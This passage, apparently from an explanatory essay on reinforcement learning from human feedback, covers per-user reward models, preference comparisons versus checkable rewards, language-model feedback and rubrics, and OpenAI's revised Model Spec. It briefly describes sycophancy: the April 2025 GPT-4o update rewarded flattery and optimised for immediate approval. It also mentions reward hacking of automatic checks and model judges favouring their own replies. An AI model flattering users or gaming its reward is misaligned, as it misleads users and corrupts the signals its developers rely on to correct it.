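The obstacle is the number of comparisons each user would have to make. Reading two long replies takes longer than watching two short clips. At half a minute per pair, the 700 comparisons used for each simulated robot in 2017 would take almost six hours. Few people would do that for a chatbot, and they would have to start again when their needs changed.

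A program needs far fewer answers if it learns a few typical kinds of user from everybody's comparisons and then works out which kind a new user is. In the example, a new user has a 25% chance of being someone who can't follow the jargon. This rises to 55% after they choose the plain answer once, and to 94% after they choose it three times. But the program can place people only in groups it has already learned. Someone who understands the jargon but wants plain words to forward to their mother would end up in the wrong group.

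Training a separate reward model for each user also wouldn't have prevented what happened with GPT-4o. A model fitted to one person's instant ratings would learn to reward flattery if that person enjoys it. Separate models would handle conflicting tastes, but they wouldn't address the difference between what someone likes now and what they would approve of later.

A user who wants plain words can ask for them in one sentence. This is a strong practical argument against fitting a reward model to a user's choices when the user can say what they want.

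### What comparisons are still for

By the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. Developers also train the model to imitate good replies, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a test. He sees most of the innovation in this last area. Comparisons are mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

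Developers often train models on both preference comparisons and checkable answers. Tülu 3, a set of models released in 2024 with its full training method, learned from about a million preference pairs and then from only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems, relied much more on checkable answers, but its last stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much those models' training relies on comparisons.

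An automatic check is a hand-written reward function, so it is open to reward hacking. It also can't measure whether an explanation was clear to the person who asked for it. Developers still need preferences for that, but language models increasingly supply them. A human comparison costs at least about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Anthropic introduced this kind of feedback on a large scale with *constitutional AI*, in which a language model chooses the reply that better fits a principle from a written list.

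Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while those from language models are consistent but biased. For instance, language models tend to favour their own replies. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share. Some studies therefore send the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model, and many companies still regard their human data as a major advantage.

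Language models also write *rubrics*, lists of criteria for judging the replies to a single prompt. One rubric, for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, had ten items, including engaging language and exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Because the rubric is based on the prompt, the assistant is rewarded partly for doing what that particular user asked. However, the user never sees the rubric and can't correct it.

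### How a user's own wishes get in

Users mostly tell an assistant what they want by typing it. In effect, developers use comparisons to teach the model to follow instructions in general. Developers also write down how much weight the model should give users' instructions. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour.

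OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, so they must understand people's intentions and values where instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of a user's preferences. The assistant can therefore use what a person has already told it to adapt to them, without a personal reward model.

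*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. Users can explicitly override some of the spec's principles, while others are weak defaults that context alone can change. In one passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes the April 2025 update. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which could apply to any system that infers a reward function from a person's choices and acts on it without asking. OpenAI's example is a user who may regret sending an angry email. The assistant can mention this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that the user will change their mind as the user's decision.

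Mowshowitz thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. A model also may not do what the Spec describes. According to Lambert, a major unknown is how much effort companies put into making their models follow such documents, and outsiders can't see how OpenAI turns the Spec into instructions for raters. The Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI intends but much weaker evidence of how an assistant will treat a particular user.

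Instructions work well for people who can say what they want. They help much less when a shopper hasn't formed a preference yet, or when someone knows only that a reply is somehow wrong. In those cases, the assistant has to ask, guess from the context, or fall back on what its raters liked.
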